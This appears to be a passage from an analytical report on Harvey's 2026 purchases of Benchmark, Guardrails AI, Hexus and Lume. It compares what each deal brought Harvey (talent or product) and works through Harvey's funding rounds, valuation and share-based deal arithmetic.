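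*Harvey strengthens asset management offering with Benchmark acquisition* (Saunders, 2026) describes the product as a searchable system that brings together an investment firm's old deal memos, financial models, emails and legal documents. For example, if a firm were offered a group of warehouses, an analyst could search for similar deals and find a 2021 memo rejecting other warehouses because a single tenant paid 60% of the rent. The analyst could then check the new leases for the same weakness and reuse parts of the old memo in the new one.

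When Harvey announced the Benchmark purchase on 16 July, it said it already had 50 asset managers among its users, including KKR, Bridgewater and Blue Owl (Harvey, 2026). The Global Legal Post gives more than 125, perhaps using a wider definition, but Harvey's own number is safer to use. Benchmark's customers together managed more than $2 trillion in investments. This is a poor indicator of Benchmark's revenue, and a few very large firms could account for most of the total.

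Harvey said that the two companies were working out how to support existing Benchmark users, with continuity of service as "a top priority", and that it would build Benchmark's capabilities into its own software. It did not say how long customers could keep using Benchmark separately. It also did not disclose the price or how many employees came with the two founders.

People disagreed about whether this took Harvey outside legal work. Chief executive Winston Weinberg said in Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Buys Benchmark Asset Management Startup* (2026) that it did not, because asset managers generate a lot of legal work that Harvey wanted to help with. Saunders saw a push beyond Harvey's core legal product. Harvey promised in its own announcement to cover a deal "from first screen to investment committee", which supports Saunders's view. In the warehouse example, reading the leases is legal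 work, but deciding whether the warehouses are worth the price is not. Blue Owl's investment teams had also been using Harvey since September 2025, so the company had already moved beyond legal work before it bought Benchmark.

### Guardrails AI

Guardrails AI, a San Francisco company, made software that checks the output of AI systems. Its chief executive, Shreya Rajpal, founded the company with Zayd Simjee. Rajpal had worked on self-driving cars at Drive.ai and on autonomous systems at Apple.

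The Guardrails software is built from validators, which are tests that an AI system's output must pass. A developer combines several validators into a guard, which sits between the system and its user. TMCnet's *Guardrails AI is Solving the LLM Reliability Problem for AI Developers* (2024), a press release from the company's launch, gives the example of preventing an attorney from citing invented cases. If an AI agent drafts a brief with 12 citations, a validator could look up each case in a database and find that one doesn't exist. The guard could then block the draft or have the agent correct it. This check would not catch a citation to a real case that doesn't support the argument, a problem that is much harder to test for automatically.

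The company's other main product, Snowglobe, tests an agent before anyone relies on it. Snowglobe creates simulated users with different personalities and has them hold long conversations with the agent. AI Engineer, a site for people who build AI systems, notes that the tests include ordinary behaviour, not just attempts to break the agent. A test of a legal tool might simulate a hurried manager who forgets to attach the contract. Developers can reuse the conversations that go badly to test later versions of the agent.

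Guardrails announced $7.5 million in seed funding in February 2024. Zetta Venture Partners led the round, and FinSMEs lists Pear VC among the other investors. Guardrails named the stockbroking app Robinhood as a customer. Developers were then downloading Guardrails' main software more than 10,000 times a month. Harvey (2026) put the monthly figure at more than 250,000 by September 2026. Automated systems often download a package afresh each time they test a program, so the number of users must be much smaller.

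Harvey wanted the Guardrails team to make its agents more reliable. These agents now work on a matter for hours or days, and an early mistake can affect all the later work before a lawyer sees it. Weinberg said every law firm asks how Harvey knows what an agent will do before using it on client work. The team was to start immediately on Harvey's Applied AI projects.

Harvey's announcement contains no plan for Guardrails' existing customers. Users of the open-source software have some protection because its Apache 2.0 licence, listed in Snyk's *guardrails-ai*, lets anyone use, copy and change the code, including for profit, but they still need someone to maintain it. Snyk, which tracks software security problems, also records an incident in which someone published compromised versions of the package.

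Guardrails AI had already told developers that it would close the servers that ran some validators, and its private registry for distributing them, on 6 August 2026. Developers could instead download the validators from PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and run them on their own machines. The notice doesn't mention a sale, and the company may have had other reasons for the closure, such as cost. But the closure came 34 days before Harvey's announcement, and it made open-source users less dependent on the team that was about to leave.

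### Talent or features

Hexus, the only one of the four whose software went to another buyer, is in the table for comparison.

| Company and date in 2026 | Product | Who joined Harvey | Reported funding | What Harvey wanted | Product and customers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexus, 21 January | Product demos and guides | About four people | $1.6 million | Faster work on software for in-house legal teams | Both went to Olto |
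| Lume, 3 March | Data integration | Two of three co-founders | $4.2 million | Help with setting up customers | Lume closed, with no announced plan for customers |
| Benchmark, 16 July | Search and analysis of past investment deals | Two co-founders and their team | Not stated | Growth in asset management | Harvey planned to integrate the product and support customers |
| Guardrails AI, 9 September | Checks and simulated tests for AI agents | Two co-founders and their team | $7.5 million | More reliable agents | Open-source code stays available, with no announced plan for paying customers |

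In January, Artificial Lawyer guessed that Harvey's later deals would bring in people rather than ready-made features. The Lume deal fits that guess closely, since Harvey took on two people and the product disappeared.

The Benchmark acquisition does not fit the description of a deal made only to hire engineers. Weinberg said that when Harvey asked its asset management customers which tools they trusted, "Benchmark came up in nearly every conversation". A company that only wanted engineers would be unlikely to start by asking customers which software they liked. Harvey also promised to integrate the product and look after its users, which takes work it could have avoided by shutting the product down.

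Harvey seems to have bought Guardrails mainly for its people. Many developers use Guardrails' software, but the code is open source, so Harvey could already use it for free. The purchase gave Harvey the people who wrote the code, and perhaps the rights to whatever Guardrails had not made public. Weinberg also spoke of putting the team's "know-how" under every agent. The main reason for doubt is Snowglobe, a ready-made system for testing agents that Harvey could use, though the company hasn't said whether it will.

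The notices from Harvey's lawyers are only weak evidence of this difference, since such notices can be incomplete. Latham & Watkins (2026) listed intellectual property advice in its notice on Benchmark. In its notice on Guardrails, Latham & Watkins (2026) listed advice on employment, pay and tax, but not on intellectual property.

Weinberg's account changed little during the year. The Next Web's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* reports that in September he expected to buy more companies, was looking mainly for strong teams rather than particular products, and treated every deal as an acqui-hire whatever its size. This is a believable description of how he chooses companies, and he may well turn down a good product with a weak team. But it doesn't describe well what Harvey got from Benchmark, where customers and software were a large part of the announced benefit. Chief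 operating officer Katie Burke said in January that Harvey was looking for both products and talent, which fits all four deals better than Weinberg's account or Artificial Lawyer's guess.

Harvey's rival Legora more clearly bought companies to add features. Saunders counted four Legora purchases between March and mid-July, including Qura for legal research, Graceview for news of regulatory changes and Cadastral for commercial property. Cadastral expanded Legora into work related to law, as Benchmark did for Harvey.

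Pear VC had invested in both Hexus and Guardrails, and Y Combinator backed both Lume and Benchmark in its winter 2023 programme. Both firms invest in many young companies, so the overlap is not evidence that either had a part in the sales.

### Harvey's money and the price of its shares

Harvey had far more money when it bought Guardrails than when it bought Hexus. In March it raised $200 million at a valuation of $11 billion, in a round led by Sequoia and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. In August it had about $350 million in annualised revenue and was in talks to raise another $500 million, according to *Harvey raises at a $15.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026). On 9 September, the same day as the Guardrails purchase, it announced a completed round of $550 million, led by Lightspeed and a new firm called Diffusion. Ambrogi and Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Raises $550m at $15.5bn Val, Buys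 Guardrails AI* (2026) both give the valuation as $15.5 billion, which matches Harvey's own announcement, while The Next Web gives $15.6 billion.

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) had passed $400 million by then, about double the $190 million at the turn of the year. Harvey said it added more than $100 million of that in the second quarter, after subtracting cancelled subscriptions. The valuation also nearly doubled between December and September because revenue grew. The multiple investors paid changed little, from about 42 times ARR to about 39, based on Harvey's own revenue figures.

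Weinberg said the September money would go to "people and compute". Harvey had just released Tenet, its first legal model since it dropped an earlier one. It made Tenet by further training Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Small acquisitions probably cost less than training more models, which is expensive. Investors had put a reported $13.3 million into Hexus, Lume and Guardrails together. Repaying that in full would have taken 2.4% of the September round, and paying five times as much would have taken 12%.

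Harvey has not said whether it paid for any of the four companies in cash, shares or both. If it used shares, its rising valuation would have let its existing owners give up less of the company. For example, if Harvey had a billion shares and bought a startup for $20 million in new ones, it would have to issue 2.5 million shares at a valuation of $8 billion, but only about 1.29 million at $15.5 billion. The startup's owners would receive 0.25% of Harvey in the first case and 0.13% in the second.

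The saving is smaller than it looks. If the valuation is right, Harvey's owners give up $20 million of value in both cases, because each share is worth more at the higher price. They gain if investors have overvalued Harvey, or if startups' prices have risen more slowly than Harvey's own. A startup's founders may ask for cash or a higher price, because $20 million in shares at the September price would be worth about $10.3 million if Harvey's valuation fell back to $8 billion.

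People from Hexus who received Harvey shares early would have done well so far. Harvey's valuation rose by 94% between December and September, but part of that increase is the $750 million that investors put in during the March and September rounds. If the published valuations include the new money, and Harvey issued few other shares, the price of each share rose by about 83%. If Harvey had promised an engineer $250,000 in shares at the December price, those shares would be worth about $460,000 at the September price, and the engineer would lose more by leaving before they vest.
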